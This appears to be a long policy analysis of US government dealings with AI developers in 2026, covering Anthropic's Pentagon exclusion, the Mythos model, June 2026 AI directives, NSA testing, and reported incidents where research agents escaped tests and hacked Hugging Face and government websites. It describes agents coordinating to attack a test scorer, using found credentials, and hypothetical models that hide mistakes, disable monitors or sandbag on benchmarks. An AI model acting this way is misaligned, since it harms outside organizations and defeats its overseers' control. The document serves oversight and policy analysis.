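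On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It claimed that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

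The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. His reason was that the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can still buy from Anthropic. The ban's reach is unclear even within defense work. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly.

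### The case for excluding a supplier that sets limits

The government's position is stronger than it appeared in Michael's memorandum. Suppose a destroyer's crew relies on an AI system to assign interceptors to a dozen incoming missiles, and the system stops because the situation resembles autonomous killing. Nobody has reported that Claude does this job. The crew has perhaps a minute, too little time to phone the vendor, reword the request or install another model. The sailors are in the same danger whether the developer intended sabotage or acted on conscience, so the majority had good reason to disregard Anthropic's motive.

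A commander also can't fully plan around a written limit, because somebody has to interpret it. Some uses clearly count as "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare", but the boundaries of both terms are very unclear. For example, a system that picks targets for a human to approve in two seconds might or might not count as autonomous. If the supplier interprets the limit, a private company has a say in the operation, and if the model does, the commander may not learn how it will apply the limit until the operation has begun.

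Training makes this harder. A developer that dislikes a certain use might sincerely train its next model to be more cautious about it, and the caution might unintentionally spread to related tasks. Nobody would call this sabotage, and the Pentagon's tests could easily miss it if the model refused only rarely. Early in the dispute, a Lawfare analysis criticized Hegseth's legal reasoning but accepted that Claude gave some cause for worry about the vendor's reliability.

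Canceling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not solve this. Lin replied that existing rules already restrict the use of excluded companies as subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem. She was right about the memorandum, but an official could still prefer one order covering every contractor to a long search through other companies' software.

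This is a good argument for refusing to depend on a supplier that reserves a veto, but a weaker one for the remedy Hegseth wanted. The two limits were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them against the Pentagon. If Amodei had signed the "all lawful uses" clause at 4:59 p.m. on February 27, the copy of Claude on the classified network would have been unchanged at 5:01 and just as likely to refuse. The department would have gained a legal right to use Claude for everything lawful, but that right would not have been enough to help a sailor whose system had just stopped.

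The Pentagon had to test Claude on realistic military tasks to find out how often it would refuse, and it needed a different model to change that rate. It reportedly asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", which suggests that some officials understood this, whatever OpenAI finally agreed to.

### Would the same reasoning reach every supplier?

Two parts of the majority's reasoning apply to any frontier AI developer, since every developer trains its models and none can fully predict how they will behave. If training a model to decline some requests is "manipulation", every company that does so could meet the definition. Ordinary software companies might also meet it. National Law Review gives the examples of a service that can cut off a customer for not paying and an application whose developer can push updates.

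This doesn't mean that the Pentagon must exclude every supplier. The statute permits exclusion but doesn't require it, and officials must still find it necessary. The majority also had a third fact that applied only to Anthropic, which had refused to accept a term that the Pentagon considered essential. A buyer may sensibly put more trust in a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses, because that supplier has at least promised not to obstruct them.

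But a promise from the company does not make its model more predictable. Judge Katsas worried at the hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", which is equally true of a model whose developer accepted every contract term. If unpredictability were the hazard, one would expect the Pentagon to have given its other suppliers' models similar scrutiny, or at least to have explained why they needed less.

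The change xAI made to Grok's instructions before its "MechaHitler" posts fits the majority's reading of "manipulate" much more clearly than anything in Anthropic's record. The Pentagon still gave xAI its award, and it added Grok to GenAI.mil four days after Lin's ruling. It may have tested Grok and been satisfied, but it did not treat a vendor's power to change a model as disqualifying in itself.

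Judge Lin thought Hegseth singled out Anthropic to punish its speech, while the appeals court thought he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. Under either explanation, Claude's behavior did not set Anthropic apart. Claude's refusals of CDC prompts are a partial exception, but the Pentagon showed no sign of treating them as a security threat before the negotiations failed.

The language of AI safety appears throughout the case. Michael and the judges referred to black boxes, hidden biases, drift and unpredictability, as a researcher worried about loss of control might. But that researcher would want to know whether Claude hides what it is doing or works around its restrictions, while the Pentagon mainly worried that Claude might openly decline a request.

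Hegseth was evidently not too dependent on Claude to act against its maker, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that buying a model makes an agency more lenient toward it. He may have found it easier to act because he believed he could turn to other suppliers. But his department had come to need unrestricted use of such models, and this seems to have shaped which risks it noticed. It saw a supplier that restricted the use of Claude as a threat, but Amodei's warning that Claude might collect more than its user intended does not seem to have led anyone to test it.

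### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, the amendment to its prototype agreement that covered classified networks. OpenAI says it rules out uses including mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Those two limits are close to the ones over which Anthropic had just lost its place, yet the Pentagon was insisting at the time that its suppliers accept all lawful uses.

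A few explanations could reconcile these accounts. The limits may restate what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids, in which case the department gave up nothing. Or OpenAI may have let the department decide what counts as surveillance or as directing a weapon. A third possibility is that OpenAI relies on its "safety stack" to block forbidden uses. In that case, its system may also refuse a request in the middle of an operation, which the government said it could not tolerate from Anthropic. The text is heavily redacted and does not show which explanation is correct.

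In a message to his staff on February 27, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" and much of what the two were telling the public "just straight up lies". The Information published the message the following week. Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival and had lost a large customer that day, so his message is an accusation by an interested party, not evidence of what the contract contains. Michael later cited it in court as another reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin noted that the message could not have influenced the designation, because the government's own index dated the article to the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

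If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon could accept limits on these subjects when they came from a supplier it trusted, or in a form that left the department in charge. That would support the government's claim that it cared about who makes the final decision, and would also mean that the Pentagon saw little danger in the limits themselves.

### What other vendors may learn about disclosing limits

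Other suppliers had good reason to study Anthropic's case. More than a hundred of its business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in total in 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures from a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, though the government did not rebut them. The appeals court was skeptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation because investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion.

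A developer that suspects its model is not ready for a certain military job could forbid the job in its usage policy, as Anthropic did, or train the model to decline it. It could also describe the problem in a report and let the Pentagon decide, or keep quiet and hope that the department's tests find the fault. After the appeals court's ruling, both a usage limit and a trained refusal could help to justify an exclusion. A written warning with no restriction attached ought to be safer for the developer, and it would be the most useful of the four options to an agency that wanted to assess the model itself.

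How safely a vendor that accepts the contract can criticize AI and the government depends on which court is right about why Hegseth acted. If the appeals court is right, the vendor can criticize both as much as it likes. But if Hegseth was punishing the criticism, as Lin found, a vendor should be careful about what it tells anyone. A company lawyer reading both rulings in October could not have known which was right and would probably have advised caution.

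Anthropic's warnings about AI have also been used against it in court. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, pointing to the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. This is only one supporter's brief, and the majority did not base its decision on those statements. But a developer that publishes an honest account of its model's dangers can now expect an opponent to quote it in court.

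The designation does not appear to have silenced the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. In September, several suppliers, including Anthropic, publicly called for slower AI development. If vendors have become more cautious, the effect is more likely to show up in private, when a company chooses not to warn a customer about using a particular model for a particular job. Both outsiders and the Pentagon would have great difficulty detecting that.

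## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 directives

In April 2026, the month after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. By mid-April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using it. In June, President Trump signed two directives, one on testing models with such capabilities and one on speeding up the use of AI in military and intelligence work. A week after the second directive, the government restricted two newer Anthropic models, and parts of the NSA lost access to one of them.

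### What Mythos Preview could do

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. Mythos Preview identified thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Geo News' *Why is NSA using Anthropic's 'Mythos' despite Pentagon ban?* (2026) gives the example of a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which the model could find and exploit overnight.

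A company can use knowledge of such a flaw to repair it, but a thief or spy can use it to break in. Anthropic therefore first offered the model to only about 40 organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

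Anthropic benefits when people believe its model is too powerful to sell openly, and some observers were skeptical of its claims. The White House seems to have taken the claims seriously. It opposed a plan to give the Mythos preview to another 70 organizations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It cited national security, but also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone.

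### Who had it while the designation stood

The courts established much about Claude Gov, but public information about the NSA and Mythos comes from journalists, who relied mostly on anonymous sources.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on April 19, reported that the NSA had access to Mythos, though Anthropic had not named it among the organizations that did. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* noted that the Pentagon was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

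The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so some use in April was to be expected. But Mythos was new, so somebody at the NSA had apparently decided to start using it while the rest of the department was removing Anthropic's products. The decision may have been sensible, since an agency can run a model in a controlled exercise without making a weapon depend on it. But it suggests that the people who most wanted the model were not very worried about the hidden sabotage that Michael had described.

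It is unclear what the NSA did with Mythos. Geo News reported that the agency used it to scan its own networks for weaknesses. In June a website reposted a headline, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (NewMaxx, 2026). According to the repost, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were also working inside the agency. A reposted headline is thin evidence, although the NSA does carry out both defensive and offensive cyber work.

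Two civilian bodies were less involved with the model. CAISI was reportedly testing it. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, did not have access to it, though Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on what the model could do. Axios added that the administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity. CISA, whose whole job is defense, therefore had less access to the model than an agency that also breaks into other countries' systems.

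### The executive order of June 2

The administration considered several responses. In early May it was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware mentions an early draft order that would have made reviews mandatory and a later draft that asked for 90 days of access. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

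He signed a reduced version on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and choose a threshold. They had 60 days, until August 1.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Pentagon. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
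3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. The whole process is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using the order to create a license or permit for new models.

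The order attaches no restrictions to a covered model. In another section, Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". Sharing a tool that finds flaws makes sense, because a small hospital's systems have flaws too and it can't afford many experts. But the label that marks a model as dangerous enough to pass the threshold also marks it as one the government may help distribute.

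The order also leaves open how to choose partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic, which was already in court with the Pentagon, was one such company.

### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. The order does not mention loss of control, deception, or models that evade their operators' oversight. The benchmark is classified, so its tests may be broader than the order requires, but nothing public suggests that they are.

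Suppose a developer submits two models. The first is excellent at hacking but stops and asks for permission whenever it reaches a system outside its task. The second is mediocre at hacking, but it lies about its work and tries to switch off its monitors. If the benchmark works as the order describes, only the first would become a covered frontier model. The second would fall below the threshold, so the government would have no reason under the order to ask for early access to it.

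In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted the NSA's director as saying that Mythos had gotten into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weak points, but many people online concluded that an AI model had overrun the government's secret networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports a correction from The Economist's defense editor, who wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood.

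If the official is right, the model was doing what its operators had asked. The same break-in by an agent told to tidy a database would be a serious loss of control. A cyber benchmark would score both cases the same, because it measures whether the model can break in, not whether anyone wanted it to.

Cyber skill matters to loss of control because an agent that cannot find a way out of its test environment will not get far, however much it misbehaves. Skill is also easier to measure than a model's tendencies, since tests of tendencies are hard to trust if the model can recognize them. An official could reasonably start with skill, treating every model that is very good at hacking as potentially hard to contain and tightening the controls around it. But the order requires no such controls, and a model that recognized the cyber benchmark might hold back on that test too.

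### Memorandum 11

On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the government's own use of AI in military and intelligence work. It comes closer to addressing loss of control than the order does. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each of these four terms, and the examples in the right-hand column show how an agent could fail to meet each definition.

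| Term | Definition in the memorandum | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | Performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | It misreads one report in ten |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | It works well until the reports arrive in a new format |
| Steerable | People can "shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives | It pursues an easier goal than the one people tried to give it |
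| Controllable | People can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" | It hides a mistake, so nobody corrects it |

The last two are a good official basis for testing whether a model stays under control. An agency that took them literally would want to know whether its monitors could catch a model that was hiding something. It would also need the vendor's help, because steering a model mostly means retraining it.

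The memorandum is weaker on incident response, which it defines as dealing with "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks. An agent that did its job perfectly using a stolen password would fit this definition badly, because its performance had not degraded and no data was missing. A security officer might still treat it as an incident, but the definition would not be much help.

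#### Vendors and their power over deployed systems

Trump also told agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system on which American forces depend, or "materially modify" one "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the need for approval applies only to modifications or to everything in the sentence. If it applies only to modifications, vendors must have no power to switch a system off at all.

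The rule lets an agency that has tested and approved a model be sure it is still using the same one. The evidence in Anthropic's lawsuits indicates that Claude Gov already met the part about modifications. Whether it met the part about preventing use depends on whether a model's trained refusals count. The rule also makes it harder to respond to some emergencies. If a developer learned from its commercial customers that a model had begun deleting its own logs, it could warn the Pentagon but could not turn the model off there. An official would have to understand the warning and act on it quickly.

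Agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. This should make it easier to abandon a bad product, which weakens one reason an agency might overlook a danger. It also gives testers several models to examine, each arriving "without delay". If all the developers train their models in similar ways, the models may share a fault, and switching suppliers would not help.

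Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes including testing and evaluation. This is useful because an agency may want to keep studying a product it no longer trusts.

The NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard test methods for AI used in national security to two White House officials for review. The methods will be published only "where appropriate". Trump also told agencies to research steerability and controllability and to plan a test range for AI. Both depend on funding from Congress.

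#### The memorandum it replaced

Trump's memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden's memorandum had made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing with AI developers. This testing included whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out harmful acts autonomously. The NSA was to develop classified tests of offensive cyber capability, while the Energy Department dealt with nuclear risks.

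Trump did not send his memorandum to the Commerce Department, and it does not mention the institute's successor, CAISI. This is partly because it mostly concerns systems the government uses, while Biden's also dealt with the safety of models that private companies release. But the new memorandum gives leading roles in testing only to agencies with operational missions. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the NSA are customers for these systems and also write the methods for testing them.

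Their growing reliance on AI does not fully explain this. The NSA had its classified cyber role in 2024, before Mythos existed and before the Pentagon had signed with any of the four developers. The change in 2026 was that a civilian body with a wider remit lost its formal place beside the NSA.

### The government takes Mythos 5 away

On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Someone had discovered a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, according to Paganini's *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA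 classified systems in hours* (2026), whose headline repeats Warner's disputed claim. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

A week later, the NSA told some analysts that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources cited by Defense One. The Economist's editor wrote that the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The NSA may have kept some earlier versions under other arrangements.

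The June 2026 directives are the best evidence in the Mythos affair that a government can restrict a model it wants. The government gave up, at least for a while, a tool its own staff were using to find vulnerabilities in its networks. But the Commerce Department made the decision, and it was not the agency using Mythos for red teaming. The NSA seems to have found out afterward. An agency that had to give up its own tool might have waited longer to impose the restrictions.

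The government was also responding to a fairly familiar danger, the misuse of a model by people. A jailbreak lets a person misuse a model, and a limit on foreign users keeps it away from some of the people who might. Neither has much to do with a model that acts against its operators. The timing was also awkward, because Trump had wanted Memorandum 11 to protect agencies from vendors that could cut them off, and the government then left a vendor little choice but to cut off its customers.

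On June 26, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Hours earlier, OpenAI had said it was restricting a new model at the administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). By then, the companies and the government were deciding access case by case, without a finished framework.

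### What happened to CAISI

The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025, and the center kept its 2024 voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Experts from other agencies can join its evaluations through the TRAINS task force, so officials with classified knowledge already had a way to work with the center.

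In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited national security in telling CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) adds that testing would continue, with results going to internal government channels. Neither is a strong source, but the Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing.

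CAISI had never given equal coverage to foreign and American models. In late 2024, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, it published a long evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI used American models mainly as a standard for comparison and found DeepSeek's models behind them in performance, cost and security. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.

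The public could read far more about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models, which the Pentagon was unlikely to buy, than about those of the American models it was already using. This may have had more to do with access than with favoritism toward the government's own suppliers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could test the models and publish the results without asking anyone. American developers supply unreleased models voluntarily and would probably stop if CAISI published everything it found. Politics may also have played a part, since competition with China was a priority for the administration.

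CAISI still tests models, and the order gives its parent agency, NIST, a consulting role in the new process. But the director of the NSA now decides which models' hacking capabilities count as dangerous.

### The NSA as judge

There are strong reasons to give the NSA this job. It employs people who break into well-defended systems for a living, so they can tell which techniques are dangerous and which are only impressive. It also has secure networks to test on. Even a critic, Hickok (2026), grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy is useful here, because a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. CAISI, with $10 million a year and a succession of directors, would have struggled to do the same work.

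General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA, decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, but he also commands people who want to use them. He leads US Cyber Command, which conducts cyber operations for the military, and after Mythos appeared he set up a task force across both organizations to get commercial AI models onto their most secret networks. The Decoder, citing Politico, reports that the task force would assess how to deploy the models safely, and that a Cyber Command officer would lead it while the NSA's AI Security Center provided most of the technical expertise. A former deputy commander told Politico that such tools were becoming essential for both offense and defense.

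The NSA's own account of the testing links it to acquiring models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", and ExecutiveGov's article *Tim Kosiba* describes talks with developers that would both serve the voluntary testing program and help the NSA acquire the best systems sooner. Kosiba promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, to make sure the agency complies with the law. This would check how people use the output, but it could miss improper actions a model took to produce it.

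This conflict is more likely to affect what the NSA's testers look for in a model than which models they test. It probably doesn't lead the agency to let dangerous models through, because the NSA may see a covered model up to 30 days before any other partner, and wanting that access gives it a reason to designate more models as covered. Testers who need a tool want to know how many flaws a model can find in a foreign router. To learn whether the model can be controlled, they would have to give it a dull task, leave a forbidden file within reach, and watch what it does. Thirty days is not long enough for everything, and the router results are much more useful to the mission.

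Safeguards create a similar conflict. Training a model to refuse hacking requests makes it safer for public use and less useful to Cyber Command. The NSA could coherently want strong safeguards for everyone else and none for itself, but it would then be relying on its own restraint and monitoring where the model was most capable and least constrained.

The NSA has long faced a version of this problem, because when it finds a flaw in widely used software, it can either tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. Trump's order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for flaws, with the NSA among those it consults, so an agency that does no spying coordinates the repairs. There is no such separation for models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model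 meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch a mistake. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

### The framework since August

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, an official confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

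On August 4, White House staff went over the AI model evaluation framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that even allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

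Critics with very different politics agreed with him. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, complained of a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework". *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article carried by the AI Now Institute, said that, based on press leaks, the framework did not seem to address many core AI safety concerns. It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from leaks, but the White House has not provided better information.

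Later, the White House told developers that the program would not cover models whose weights are available to the public, according to ExecutiveGov. Anyone, including the government, can test those models, but usually only after release, when it is too late to recall them. If a developer published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, the framework would not give the government early access to it.

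Kosiba would not confirm that the scheme was running or that any company had used it. The clearest public account of a review comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said the company did not have to put its new model, GPT-6 Astra, through the process, "but we of course did it," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

OpenAI considered Astra its first model with a critical level of cyber capability. In late August, the company disclosed that an experimental version had gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff had not noticed immediately. OpenAI then strengthened its protections and released the model in stages from September 3. Anews' *OpenAI says new GPT-6 Astra model can detect high-severity security flaws* (2026) reports that Altman said government officials had asked for no changes to the safety measures.

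Officials may have examined the improved protections and found them good enough. Or they may have tested only how well Astra could hack, which is all the order requires the benchmark to measure, and left OpenAI to judge whether it would stay within its limits. Altman has an interest in presenting the review as a success. The government has published no account of its own and has not disclosed whether the NSA named Astra a covered frontier model.

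## How the government responded when suppliers' agents broke into outside systems

Six weeks before OpenAI began releasing Astra, it admitted that its agents had broken into another company's systems. By late September 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta had reported their own incidents. All four companies had supplied models to US defense agencies, directly or through contractors. Those agencies now had evidence of misbehavior that affected real organizations.

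The White House and Congress both took up the matter. The Pentagon put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil five days after OpenAI published its full account of the most serious incident.

### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

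The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after the attack began, and the company disclosed its role on July 21. About a week later, it said its models had targeted three more companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

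The incident fits the broader meaning of loss of control, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and OpenAI did not realize what they were doing until the attack was over. It was not loss of control in the strict sense the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses, since OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude had compromised real systems at three organizations, the first of them in April, according to the security company Sophos (2026). Anthropic revealed a fourth hacking incident in September, CBS News reported. Another Anthropic model, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, used the State Department's live website instead. It left 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August, according to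 TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The department said its systems had not been compromised.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights site, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Transluce found further activity aimed at the Justice Department and websites in five states, though it could not clearly tie all of it to OpenAI. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reported that Australia's prime minister had said earlier that week that an OpenAI agent hacked the country's national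 healthcare database.

Google and Meta have also reported agents going rogue, according to CNN. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes their cases as part of a wider series of attempts to break into the systems of companies, universities and government bodies, some of which succeeded.

### Talks, letters and inquiries

The White House met with developers about its testing framework on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret work on safety measures. It reported that the companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. If the companies were worried about their contracts, the government had a good opportunity to ask them for test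 results or prompt reports of future incidents.

President Trump ordered the framework in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to count it as a response. It probably would also have missed the model that did most of the damage, because it lets the government see models before release and OpenAI never intended to release this one. An internal research model could misbehave for months without officials seeing it under the framework.

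Trump wanted to avoid overreacting. "We have to be careful in both ways," he told reporters in the week before the meeting, adding that he did not want restrictions that would leave the United States "second to China". Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that the country still had no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating these models. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

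Semafor's *View* defended the secrecy. Its columnist thought that nobody could yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones. That is a reasonable purpose for a government, but the incidents raised a different question about what a model might do without being asked.

Some members of Congress wanted a stronger response. A bipartisan Senate letter of August 3 cited the Hugging Face breach as proof that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge", according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Assodigitale's *Casa Bianca, controlli riservati sui modelli di IA prima del rilascio* reported that the House Homeland Security Committee had asked Altman for an explanation. After the September disclosures, Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the House's AI caucus,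 told CNN he saw "another example of a loss of human control".

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Either inquiry might produce evidence the Pentagon could use, but neither changes how the Pentagon runs a model.

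The agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents had visited gave reassuring answers. The SEC said it was not aware of any unauthorized access to nonpublic information, the Commerce Department said the Census data were already public, and the Education Department said it had found no evidence that its systems were affected. OpenAI said none of the incidents was a breach.

Those answers address the harm to the websites, which a security office naturally checks first. A buyer of OpenAI's products would also want to know why an agent had used login details it found online to collect public data. The same behavior could do much more harm on a network that holds sensitive files. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude into government systems.

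In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for developers, the official response that came closest to addressing the problem. Nvidia, Hugging Face and Red Hat started their own project, SAFE, to gather confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, according to Assodigitale.

### The Pentagon's purchases after July

A search of news coverage found no change to a Pentagon contract, security authorization or deployment in response to the incidents.

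The department expanded its use of OpenAI's products at the end of August, when it added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. This was almost two months later than Konkel and Kelley (2026) had reported in June in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. But OpenAI did not learn until after early July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the delay must have started for another reason.

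The incident could still have lengthened ChatGPT's security testing. The last few weeks of that testing would have been an ideal time to check for the behavior OpenAI had just disclosed. The Pentagon could have given ChatGPT an impossible task and watched whether it tried to get around its restrictions. It is not known whether anyone ran such a test.

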